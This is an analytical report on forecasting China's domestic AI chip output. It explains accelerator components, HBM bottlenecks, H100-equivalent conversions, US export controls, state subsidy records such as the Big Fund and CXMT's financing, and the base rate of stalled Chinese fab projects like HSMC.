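# Forecasting China's domestic AI chip output from subsidy and factory evidence

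## What an AI chip is made of and what limits China's output

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Training one of the strongest ("frontier") models takes tens of thousands of accelerators. Most of the world's supply comes from the American company Nvidia, and since 2022 the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. The Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years earlier, and it now wants Chinese companies to train frontier models on chips that China makes itself.

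Nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many AI chips China makes. Huawei, whose Ascend series leads the Chinese field, does not publish its output. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) collects estimates for 2025 that range from 200,000 Ascends (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm). Some of that fourfold spread is real disagreement, and some probably comes from people counting different things. Forecasters have to work from indirect evidence: subsidy records, stalled factories, chips that engineers have cut open, reports on capacity, and estimates of how many foreign parts Chinese firms have stockpiled. Interpreting this evidence requires knowing how an AI chip is put together.

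### Logic, memory and the package

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the finished device, properly called a package. An accelerator is a package that holds two kinds of silicon.

The logic die does the computing. Its speed depends on its size, its design and its process node, the generation of manufacturing that sets how densely a factory can pack transistors. (Node names such as "7 nm" no longer correspond to a physical measurement.) Chip-printing machines cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several dies side by side. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one logic die. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main product of 2025, has two of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of only about 400 mm². Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve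 yield, the share of dies that work, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores the model's numbers and delivers them to the logic die. It consists of ordinary memory dies (DRAM) piled vertically into stacks. Thousands of fine wires connect each stack to the logic die next to it, and without them the arithmetic units would be idle much of the time for lack of data. The 910C has 128 GB of HBM in eight stacks of 16 GB. Nvidia's B300 also has eight stacks, but of a much newer and larger kind. The 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950, probably has no HBM. Epoch AI infers from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph that Huawei used a slower, more plentiful memory similar to that in phones.

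Huawei, the telecoms and phone maker, designs the Ascend chips. Cambricon is a smaller Chinese designer whose chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes logic dies that other companies design. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is starting to make HBM, as is the much smaller XMC. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies and also made the roughly 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained through intermediaries (the "die bank"). South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and the American firm Micron make nearly all the world's HBM.

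### From wafer to finished chip

Each 910C contains two logic dies, and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a 300 mm silicon wafer. SMIC builds up the circuits layer by layer, using light to print each pattern. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China cannot buy, so SMIC prints them in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The extra passes slow the factory down and create more chances for errors.

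Technicians then test the finished wafer, saw it into dies and throw away the bad ones. Epoch AI estimates that this takes one to four weeks in the American supply chain. Meanwhile, a memory maker has been making DRAM wafers, cutting vertical channels through them, filling the channels with copper, thinning the wafers, and bonding the dies into stacks, which a single bad layer can ruin.

In packaging, an assembly firm mounts the two logic dies and the eight memory stacks on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them, then encloses and tests the package. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks for Nvidia's chips, and Chinese lines are unlikely to be faster. If the package fails, the firm can lose the good dies and memory inside it.

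All this means new factories take months to add to chip output. In its model of Huawei, Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished chip, so capacity that opens in September would add nothing to that year's output.

### The accounting rule

A package needs all its parts, and the scarcer one sets the total:

> finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

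Suppose a company has 1,000 working logic dies and 3,200 working memory stacks, and each of its chips needs two dies and eight stacks. It has enough dies for 500 chips but only enough memory for 400, so it starts 400. If 80% of the packages work, it ends up with 320 chips and 200 unused logic dies. Another 1,000 dies would not raise that total. Ten percent more memory would raise it to 352, and increasing the packaging yield from 80% to 90% would raise it to 360.

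The same arithmetic can be used to check published figures. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put China's purchases of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, "sufficient for 1.6M Ascend 910C packages". That figure is 13 million divided by the eight stacks in each package, with no allowance for packages that fail. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, the same memory gives 1.3 million working chips. Neither figure is wrong, but a forecaster who adds one group's number to another's has to know which already subtracts the losses.

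"Good dies" and "good stacks" include only those available for this chip in this period. SMIC makes phone processors on the same lines as Ascends, and Huawei has to share CXMT's memory with Cambricon and others. Unused dies and stacks carry over to the next year, which is how the die bank could support Ascend production through 2024 and 2025. For a chip like the 950PR, the memory term counts whatever memory replaces the HBM.

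The scarcest input can change within a year or so. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main constraint for American designers in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM has been since then. For China, Epoch AI, Patel and colleagues, and *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, all identify HBM as the bottleneck. These sources are not fully independent, because Epoch AI and IFP both take their figures for CXMT's HBM output from SemiAnalysis. Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) adds other evidence of a shortage, relaying a report that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory.

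So news of more SMIC capacity, taken alone, says little about how many accelerators China will finish while memory is the scarce part.

### What "one million chips" can mean

Counting packages gives an Ascend the same weight as a B300, which is several times faster. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same rated speed. The H100 was the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

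IFP does the same with the B300 as its unit (B300e). It compares chips by total processing performance, which is operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 and the B300 about 60,000, so one B300e is about 3.8 H100e.

An Ascend 910C comes to about 0.8 H100e. The newer Ascend 950 comes to only about 0.5, since it has much less silicon. (The comparison is a little unfair to the 950, which can do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic directly. The 910C cannot, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed.) With these ratios, and leaving out packaging losses, "one million" could be any of the following:

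| One million... | Logic dies | Packages | H100e | B300e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logic dies for the 910C | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 105,000 |
| Ascend 910C packages | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 210,000 |
| Ascend 950 packages | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 130,000 |
| H100e, in Ascend 950s | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 260,000 |

Forecasts of dies, finished chips and computing power can differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 finished Ascends because of a memory shortage. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output will rise nearly 90%, from 800,000 packages in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. Its computing power rises only about 66%, from 530,000 to 880,000 H100e, because half of the 2026 chips are the slower 950PR.

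H100e is a rating on paper that leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips fall further short in practice than the ratings suggest. Huawei can compare better with Nvidia on other measures, though. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in H100e but 3.2% in memory bandwidth.

### What "domestic" can mean

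A "Chinese" or "domestic" AI chip may be one that a Chinese company designed, one whose logic dies a Chinese factory made, or one in which every part comes from China. Output figures differ enormously depending on the definition. Huawei's 910C is a Chinese design, but when engineers took one apart they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. As late as October 2025, IFP noted that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found foreign parts, and thought it possible that China had not yet made such chips in volume on its own.

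Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, all designed in China. About 240,000 of them use Chinese HBM, and another 750,000 are 950PRs, whose slower memory could also be Chinese. If SMIC made the logic for all of these, between 240,000 and 990,000 chips would have Chinese design, logic and memory. Even 240,000 may be too high, because Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year*, that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet.

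You and colleagues suggest that the Commerce Department's low figure of 200,000 for 2025 may cover only chips from an all-Chinese supply chain. This can't be right if the supply chain includes memory, because IFP, citing SemiAnalysis, puts CXMT's output that year at about 40,000 HBM stacks, enough for 5,000 910Cs. The suggestion makes more sense if the department was counting all chips with Chinese logic dies, regardless of where their memory came from.

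None of the three meanings extends to the factory's machines. A chip made entirely in China today still depends on Dutch lithography equipment.

### The export controls that matter

Most of the limits on the parts above come from American rules. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from another Washington think tank, the modern series starts in April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE. The dates that bear on AI chips are these:

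- **2019–2020.** In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling to a company without a licence. In 2020 it extended the ban to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, which ended Huawei's legal access to TSMC. Washington also persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for selling EUV equipment to SMIC (July 2019), and added SMIC to the list in December 2020.
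- **October 2022.** The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the tools for making them, to China as a whole. It then brought Japan and the Netherlands, the other main toolmaking countries, partly into line.
- **October 2023.** New thresholds caught the slightly slowed-down chips that Nvidia had designed for China after the first rule.
- **December 2024.** On 2 December the department announced controls on HBM, with full compliance due by the 31st. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in between, by Patel and colleagues' count.
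- **2025.** In January the department told contract chipmakers to check more carefully whom they were really working for, and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. It announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme. From April, Nvidia needed a licence even for the H20, a weak chip made for China.
- **January 2026.** The department began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than any Huawei makes, case by case. By June the Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies buy the chips that Washington had approved, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).
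- **November 2026.** A rule in force since the 19th requires a licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and leaves contract chipmakers fewer ways to clear an unfamiliar customer's order.

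The 2020 rule and the HBM rule matter most for forecasting output because they cut off the two foreign parts that Ascends had relied on. The January 2026 change affects how many chips China has, and perhaps its demand for domestic ones, but does not directly affect how many it can make.

### Calibration and 90% intervals

With inputs this uncertain, a single number for 2028 would be nearly useless without saying how far off it might be. Forecasters usually attach probabilities. When a calibrated forecaster calls 100 events 70% likely, about 70 of them happen. If only 50 do, the forecaster is overconfident, however reasonable each forecast sounded.

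A 90% interval applies the same idea to a quantity. It is a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten, so a forecaster who publishes twenty such ranges should expect about two misses, and one miss is weak evidence against the forecaster. A range must also be narrow enough to be useful. A range from ten thousand to ten million chips would nearly always contain the true value, but it is too wide to be informative.

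You and colleagues estimate Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is narrow for a company that publishes no figures. Bernstein, an equity research firm, estimated 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs for the same year. At You and colleagues' conversion rates, that is about 390,000 H100e, well below the bottom of their range. They trusted SemiAnalysis more because its work was more detailed. That is a sensible reason, but the interval is reliable only if that choice was right.

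## Subsidy records

Funding records are the earliest evidence of future chip output. A factory that will make chips in 2028 has to raise capital, borrow and order machines years earlier, and in China the state supplies much of the capital through companies that must file public records. These filings are far more exact than anything outsiders know about Huawei's production, but they measure investment, so a forecaster still has to estimate how much output it will produce and when.

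### The Big Fund

The central government supports the chip industry mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. It mostly buys shares in chip companies, and often in the subsidiaries that own particular factories. It has had three phases, each a separate company.

Phase I of the Big Fund dates from 2014. Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund* gives its size as RMB 98.7 billion, and Fortune (2024) gives RMB 138.7 billion. The lower figure is the fund's registered capital, and the higher one is what it eventually raised. *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), a news summary by the market-research firm TrendForce, reports that the money went to 23 companies, including SMIC, the toolmaker Naura and YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory. Phase II followed in 2019 with about RMB 204 billion. Its largest investment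 was about $1.5 billion in SMIC, and it also bought stakes in CXMT and YMTC.

Phase III of the Big Fund was registered on 24 May 2024 with RMB 344 billion ($47.5 billion) from 19 shareholders (TechNode, *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital*, 2024). It has shifted from building factories to funding tools, materials, packaging and AI chip designers. According to TrendForce, one of its flagship deals put RMB 450 million into Piotech Jianke, which develops machines for bonding memory dies into HBM stacks. Not all Big Fund money goes to chips. In March 2026, Digitimes reported that the fund had backed a $362 million investment in Galbot, a maker of humanoid robots.

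In late 2025 China added a fund larger than the Big Fund, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund. It is meant to mobilise up to RMB 1 trillion for semiconductors, AI and other "hard tech" over fifteen to twenty years, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026).

These headline sums are registered capital, the amount shareholders have promised to pay in, not money that chipmakers have received. Within days of Phase III's registration, Asia Business Daily reported that the finance ministry had paid in about RMB 60 billion. That figure matches the ministry's 17.44% share of the total, so the newspaper had almost certainly mistaken a promise for a payment. Shareholders do usually pay. Phase II's shareholders had paid in RMB 199.9 billion of their promised RMB 204.15 billion by December 2025, six years after its founding, according to CXMT's *招股说明书* (2025), the prospectus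 for the memory maker's stock-market listing.

### Cities, banks, tax relief and power bills

Chinese cities often take more risk than the central fund does. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that when CXMT began in 2016, the city of Hefei put up RMB 14.4 billion of the 18 billion needed for the first phase. Shanghai runs its own chip funds and recently raised the third from RMB 0.5 billion to 6 billion, according to DQ India's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*.

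Adding local and central sums counts some money twice, because some local money is invested through the Big Fund. For example, Beijing E-Town, a city investment company, subscribed RMB 10 billion to Phase II of the fund, which holds 24.7% of CXMT's Beijing factory company. E-Town also owns 31.7% of that company directly.

Bank loans may matter as much as shares. In mid-2025 CXMT had six yuan loan contracts of at least RMB 5 billion each, worth RMB 82 billion in all, and one dollar loan of $1.07 billion. The lenders were mostly state-owned banks, and two of the loans run until 2044. Two companies owned by Hefei guaranteed the oldest loans. CXMT's shareholders had lost RMB 16.3 billion in 2023 alone, and few private lenders would offer such a company a twenty-year loan. The subsidy is the difference between the interest CXMT pays and what a commercial bank would have charged, which can't be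 calculated from a list of contracts.

Tax relief is easier to see, but it saves a young chipmaker little until it makes a profit. Two of CXMT's three main operating companies pay income tax at 15% and the third pays the standard 25%, according to an English translation of the prospectus posted by saranormous. But the group owed only RMB 2.3 million in income tax for 2024 because it was losing money. The lower rate started to matter in 2025, when the group became profitable.

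Grants and land are the least clearly documented subsidies. CSIS lists free land and government grants among the standard forms of support, and puts state support for Naura at $1.3 billion in 2021. Listed companies itemise many of their grants in annual reports, but CXMT's table of one-off gains has no separate line for grants, perhaps because the company books them as ordinary income.

Since 2025 some provinces have also subsidised the users of domestic chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres running on Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. This support does not appear in chipmakers' accounts. While memory is scarce, it can change who buys accelerators and at what price, but it cannot increase the number made. It would have more effect on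 output if supply caught up with demand.

The largest gap in the records is Huawei, China's most important AI chip company, which is privately held and publishes no prospectus. Company filings therefore give forecasters a fairly clear picture of subsidies to CXMT and SMIC but very little information about Huawei's. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, from November 2024, quotes an observer saying that the state planning agency had "basically given Huawei a blank check". Shenzhen's city government also funds PXW, a chip factory that works closely with Huawei.

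### From a fund to a working factory

CXMT's second Hefei factory shows how long the money takes. The company that owns it, Changxin Xinqiao, has RMB 53.95 billion in registered capital, of which Big Fund Phase II holds 26.99%, or RMB 14.56 billion. The steps were these:

1. **October 2019.** The state registers Phase II.
2. **January 2021.** CXMT sets up Xinqiao.
3. **October 2023.** Phase II's investment in Xinqiao becomes public, four years after the fund's own registration. The shareholders have since paid in 99% of Xinqiao's capital.
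4. **Late 2023.** Machines are arriving. CXMT's deposits, most of them now lodged with customs for imported equipment, have risen from RMB 187 million to 703 million in a year. They fall to 65 million by the end of 2024.
5. **2024.** Finished plant and equipment on the group's books jumps from RMB 84 billion to 153 billion. Xinqiao sells RMB 3.2 billion of memory.
6. **First half of 2025.** Xinqiao sells another RMB 6.0 billion, nearly twice as much as in the whole previous year, and still loses 1.4 billion.
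7. **2027.** Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's Hefei and Beijing sites to reach full production.

The first substantial sales came about five years after the fund was registered, and full production will come about eight years after registration. Sales began about a year after the Big Fund invested, but Xinqiao was already almost three years old when it received that investment and had probably begun building with other money. The customs and equipment figures cover all of CXMT, including its Beijing factory, so they give only rough dates for Xinqiao's purchases.

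Chipmakers also don't always install equipment soon after buying it. In July 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and CSIS concluded that many tools were probably still awaiting installation. Chinese firms had been buying ahead of expected export controls. A surge in equipment spending before expected controls is therefore a weaker predictor of the next year's wafer output than it normally would be.

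Phase III has also started slowly. Its main sub-fund for tools and materials, SDIC Jixin, dates from 31 December 2024, according to DQ India's *China's Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*. Digitimes reported the phase's first investment, in Piotech Jianke, only in September 2025, sixteen months after Phase III was registered. Piotech Jianke is a toolmaker, and its machines must still pass tests in a chipmaker's factory before they can be used in production. American Affairs attributes the delay to officials' caution after the fund's corruption scandals and to a change in who supervises the fund.

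### Does the money work?

In July 2022, the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency put Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's president, under investigation. It was also investigating Lu Jun, who had run the firm that managed the fund's investments. Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, came under investigation the same month, and a court gave him a suspended death sentence in 2025. Unigroup had gone bankrupt in 2021 after a debt-financed buying spree. Together with stalled projects such as Wuhan's HSMC, these cases can give the impression that much of the money was wasted.

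But Unigroup was also the parent of YMTC, which survived and became a serious maker of flash memory. CXMT is an even stronger argument for patient investment. It had accumulated losses of about RMB 36.7 billion by the end of 2025, the year it made its first annual profit. Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as RMB 61.8 billion, up 156%. Hefei's investors never sold down their stake in the bad years, when a commercial fund would probably have given up.

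Two things weaken the case for crediting CXMT's growth to subsidy alone. CXMT licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, from the Canadian-owned firm that had bought them, and it hired engineers from Qimonda, Micron and Samsung. Much of its recent boom also came from higher prices. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT shipped only 11% more memory in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, while its average price rose about 57%. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to capacity during a shortage.

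Subsidies look less effective in studies of many firms than in the CXMT case. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) sorted by purpose the direct subsidies that China's listed companies reported between 2007 and 2018, and compared them with each firm's productivity, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and capital. Subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, and the firms that received them went on to have slower productivity growth. Even grants for R&D or new equipment had no positive link to productivity growth, and only employment rose. An IMF working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimated that China's industrial policies cost about 4% of GDP a year and that the resulting misallocation lowers the whole economy's productivity by 1.2%.

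These results matter less for chip forecasts than they first appear to. The first study covers all listed industries, leaves out the Big Fund's share purchases, and cannot fully separate the effect of subsidies from the government's habit of helping weak firms. More importantly, a factory can have high output despite low productivity. CXMT spends over 30% more per bit than its rivals to make DDR5, the current standard type of memory, so it would look bad in a productivity study, but it still makes a great deal of memory. Subsidizing an inefficient factory can therefore achieve the government's goal if it cares more about supply than efficiency.

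Two studies deal with chips specifically. The OECD's *Measuring Distortions in International Markets* (2019) examined 21 large semiconductor firms from 2014 to 2018 and found more than $50 billion in government support. Firms in many countries received tax breaks and R&D money, but government share purchases on better terms than private investors would offer were concentrated in China. The OECD did not test whether the support raised output. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues modeled the effects of support in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024). They found that chipmakers learn from their own accumulated production, but less than people commonly assume, and that much knowledge crosses borders through licensing, foreign investment and work with foreign customers. They also thought that China's subsidies were not out of line with other countries' after allowing for the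 size of its market.

If that is right, a yuan spent today should buy less than a yuan spent in 2018. SMIC and CXMT built their first capacity with foreign machines installed by foreign engineers, and export controls have since blocked many of those sources. CXMT has had no access to American equipment since January 2025, according to an article in American Affairs. Domestic tools may replace some of what was lost. According to the same article, new Chinese factories could run with half their tools made at home by 2028, even without government support.

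### How far a new subsidy should move a forecast

People overreact to most subsidy announcements, partly because the announcements are predictable. The Big Fund's phases arrived in 2014, 2019 and 2024, so anyone forecasting in 2023 should have assumed a third one. Phase III was originally meant to raise $27 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China pours more money into Big Fund III*, so only about $20 billion of the final total was news. That money is spread over many years and many kinds of company.

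The rest is a question of timing. The delays at CXMT and in Phase III suggest roughly these dates, which are judgements rather than measurements:

| Record | When the money moved | First year it could noticeably raise AI chip output |
|---|---|---|
| Payment into a named factory | 2023–2024 | 2025–2027 |
| CXMT's share sale | July 2026 | 2028 |
| Phase III stake in a toolmaker | 2025–2026 | 2028, more likely 2029 |
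| A new fund registered now | Not yet | 2029 or later |

CXMT's share sale is the most relevant of these for 2028. CXMT priced it in July 2026 to raise about RMB 57.9 billion, nearly double the 29.5 billion that its listed projects required, according to China Securities Journal (2026). It could spend the surplus on HBM, but none of the three projects has HBM in its title, and Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of CXMT's wafer capacity was making HBM at the end of 2025. Ordinary memory has also been so profitable that CXMT has a commercial reason to keep that share small, unless the government presses it to make more HBM.

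A fund registered today should not change the 2027 forecast. For 2028, if the money has a one-in-five chance of reaching a memory or packaging line in time, and would then add 10% to the year's output, the expected gain is 2%. That is negligible compared with the fourfold disagreement about how many chips Huawei made in 2025, so it makes more sense to raise the top of the 2028 range slightly and leave the middle unchanged. From 2029 the effect could be several times larger, especially if the money goes to HBM.

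The factories' own filings deserve more weight. A jump in paid-in capital, customs deposits or finished equipment at a company that makes the scarce part could reasonably change a forecast for the following year or two by 5 or 10%. More filings may soon be available, because YMTC has begun preparing its own listing, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026).

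## Failed and stalled chip factories

Company filings could also have exposed the best-known failure in China's chip industry long before it collapsed. Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) of Wuhan promised chips more advanced than any then made in mainland China, took billions of yuan from a district government, and never produced any. Commentators often cite HSMC as a reason to doubt Chinese chip plans in general. How much doubt it justifies depends on how often such projects fail and how closely today's new factories resemble it.

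### Hongxin in Wuhan

Most of what outsiders know about HSMC's founders comes from an investigation that 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, published in January 2021. The original has disappeared, but two English versions survive, in Gan's *Out of bargaining chips* and Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist*.

The company's founder called himself Cao Shan and carried business cards describing him as a vice-president of TSMC. 36Kr found that his real name was Bao Enbao, that he had only a primary-school education, and that TSMC had no such vice-president. He failed to persuade officials in several cities, including Hefei, which had already backed CXMT. Wuhan's Dongxihu district took him on because it wanted a chip success of its own, as another district of the city had YMTC. Neither Cao nor his two main partners had any experience in the industry.

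The dates below come from 36Kr's account, Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) and the South China Morning Post's *China’s semiconductors*.

- **November 2017.** Cao registers a company in Beijing. Four days later that company and the district set up HSMC. The Beijing company takes 90% for a promised RMB 1.8 billion, and the district takes 10% for RMB 200 million. The announced investment is RMB 128 billion, of which 52 billion is for the first phase.
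- **Early 2018.** Construction begins. HSMC plans to make 14 nm chips, then 7 nm.
- **January and March 2019.** The district puts in another RMB 8 billion.
- **Mid-2019.** Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research and development at TSMC, becomes chief executive. Engineers join because of him.
- **November 2019.** A Wuhan court freezes 220,000 m² of HSMC's land for three years after a contractor complains of unpaid bills.
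- **22 December 2019.** HSMC holds a ceremony for the arrival of a lithography machine from ASML.
- **20 January 2020.** HSMC mortgages the unused machine to a local bank for RMB 580 million. Two days later, unpaid building workers storm the district government's offices.
- **June 2020.** Chiang resigns.
- **30 July 2020.** The district discloses that RMB 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion has never arrived.
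- **November 2020.** A company owned by the district takes full control.
- **26 February 2021.** HSMC tells its remaining staff of about 240 to resign and says it has no plans to resume work.

Press accounts disagree on some details. The Post dates the takeover to December 2020, but the change of owner was already public on 10 November. Caixin gives the planned output as 30,000 chips a year at each node, which would take only a few hundred wafers. This is probably a mistake for the 30,000 wafers a month that HSMC advertised on its website.

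Most of the RMB 128 billion that Peng's *Have HSMC’s hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* described as vanished never existed. Subtracting the district's figure for the funding shortfall from the planned investment leaves RMB 15.7 billion, close to the RMB 15.3 billion that 36Kr found in the city planning commission's records for the end of 2019. Boyd wrote that HSMC received about RMB 1.5 billion a month from March 2019, which would have pushed the total past RMB 20 billion by December. Gan described a single payment in March, which fits the other figures.

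36Kr calculated that HSMC should still have had RMB 12.4 billion when it ran out of money, but it had little more than RMB 10 million. The calculation assumes that the RMB 15.3 billion was cash. If the planners were counting the value of work and assets, much less money is missing.

### What outsiders could have known

Chiang and the ASML machine were real, which helps explain why HSMC convinced so many people. ASML's assessors reportedly praised HSMC's engineers above any other team they had met in mainland China. The machine was an NXT:1980Di, part of a family of scanners that Patel and colleagues consider fully capable of 7 nm-class production. An industry source told Caixin that SMIC had about ten such machines, although the Wuhan government had called HSMC's the only one on the mainland that could make 7 nm chips.

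HSMC's building had much worse problems than its lithography machine. The company had hired a contractor that had never built a chip factory and given it old drawings of another company's plant, which was TSMC's according to Boyd and SMIC's according to Gan. The floor was not level, and workers had to raise the ceiling before the machine would fit.

Some of the warning signs were public from the start. HSMC had registered capital of RMB 2 billion for a project of RMB 128 billion, and its majority owner was four days old. Corporate records also showed that this owner had not paid its RMB 1.8 billion. The court order followed in November 2019, and the mortgage on the machine was listed in a commercial database of business records. A careful forecaster could have written HSMC off by early 2020, about six months before the district admitted the shortfall.

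Chiang's resignation in June 2020 was less useful as a warning because Caixin's *Chief Executive Quits Troubled $18.5 Billion Chinese Chip Champ* (2020) appeared only on 19 November, after the takeover.

Watching the site would have helped even less. A former engineer told the Post that more than 2,000 workers came every day before the pandemic and that everything seemed to be in full swing, but Caixin heard that construction had largely stopped in the second half of 2019. When Caixin's reporters visited in early 2021 for *Idle Cranes, Unfinished Buildings Are All That’s Left*, they found three unfinished buildings, which might have looked like progress from above.

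### Five other stalled projects

NPR reported that Joseph Lee, a Taiwanese entrepreneur, started Tacoma in Nanjing in 2015, pledging to raise $3 billion, and co-founded Dehuai in Huai'an a year later. Tacoma went bankrupt in July 2020 after failing to attract investors. Dehuai also went bankrupt, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions*, anti-corruption authorities arrested its executives in 2021. The article estimates that about a dozen failed projects cost investors $50–100 billion. This estimate is doubtful because the article lists Dehuai twice, once under its English name, with different investment figures. The estimate probably also includes money that investors never paid.

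The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced a $10 billion factory in Chengdu in 2017, ran into financial trouble and gave up the project in 2018. It formally suspended operations in May 2020. The building stood idle for about five years until Shanghai Huali (HLMC), part of the Hua Hong group, moved to take it over in 2023.

**Quanxin in Jinan.** Cao Shan ran this company too. It started in 2019 and also aimed to make 14 nm-class chips, but it never ordered equipment or built a factory. It suspended operations in 2021.

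**Fujian Jinhua.** Jinhua is the only one of these five that export controls stopped. It had a factory and had begun trial production of DRAM when the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. American prosecutors accused it of using technology stolen from Micron. The company survived and later revived its memory plans.

Most of the others failed for lack of money. The best-known successes, such as CXMT, started with money and experienced people. A former chief operating officer of SMIC ran YMTC, for example. SMIC had run factories for almost two decades before it reached 14 nm, the node where HSMC planned to start.

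### A base rate

A list of famous failures can't show how often chip projects fail, because it leaves out the ones that worked. A fairer sample starts from a list made before the results were known. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, August 2019), published for the US International Trade Commission, includes such a list. It draws partly on an industry database and covers 14 projects in China that had no output yet or were on hold.

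The table below counts a project as a success if it reached volume production by the end of 2022, a little over three years later. The outcomes are judgements. The table omits the fourteenth project, an XMC memory plant in Wuhan, because its result is hard to classify. It adds four failures missing from VerWey's list, all by companies that existed by the end of 2019. An "experienced" operator already ran a chip factory in volume production.

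| Project | Operator | Planned wafers a month | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, Shanghai | Experienced | 35,000 | Yes |
| HLMC (Hua Hong), Shanghai | Experienced | 40,000 | Yes |
| Hua Hong, Wuxi | Experienced | 40,000 | Yes |
| Nexchip, Hefei (with Taiwan's Powerchip) | Experienced | 40,000 | Yes |
| SK Hynix contract chips, Wuxi | Experienced | 100,000 | Yes |
| GlobalFoundries, Chengdu | Experienced | 85,000 | No |
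| CXMT, Hefei | New | 125,000 | Yes |
| YMTC, Wuhan | New | 300,000 | Yes |
| CanSemi, Guangzhou | New | 40,000 | Yes |
| Fujian Jinhua | New | 60,000 | No |
| Tacoma, Nanjing | New | 40,000 | No |
| Tsinghua Unigroup, Chengdu | New | 300,000 | No |
| Tsinghua Unigroup, Nanjing | New | 200,000 | No |
| *Added:* HSMC, Wuhan | New | 30,000 | No |
| *Added:* Quanxin, Jinan | New | Unknown | No |
| *Added:* Dehuai, Huai'an | New | Unknown | No |
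| *Added:* AMS, Huai'an (memory) | New | About 8,000 | No |

With so few cases, the raw success rate is unreliable. Three successes out of three would imply that failure is impossible. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

> estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (projects + 2)

| Group | Successes | Estimate | 90% interval |
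|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey's list | 8 of 13 | 60% | 39–79% |
| With the four added failures | 8 of 17 | 47% | 29–66% |
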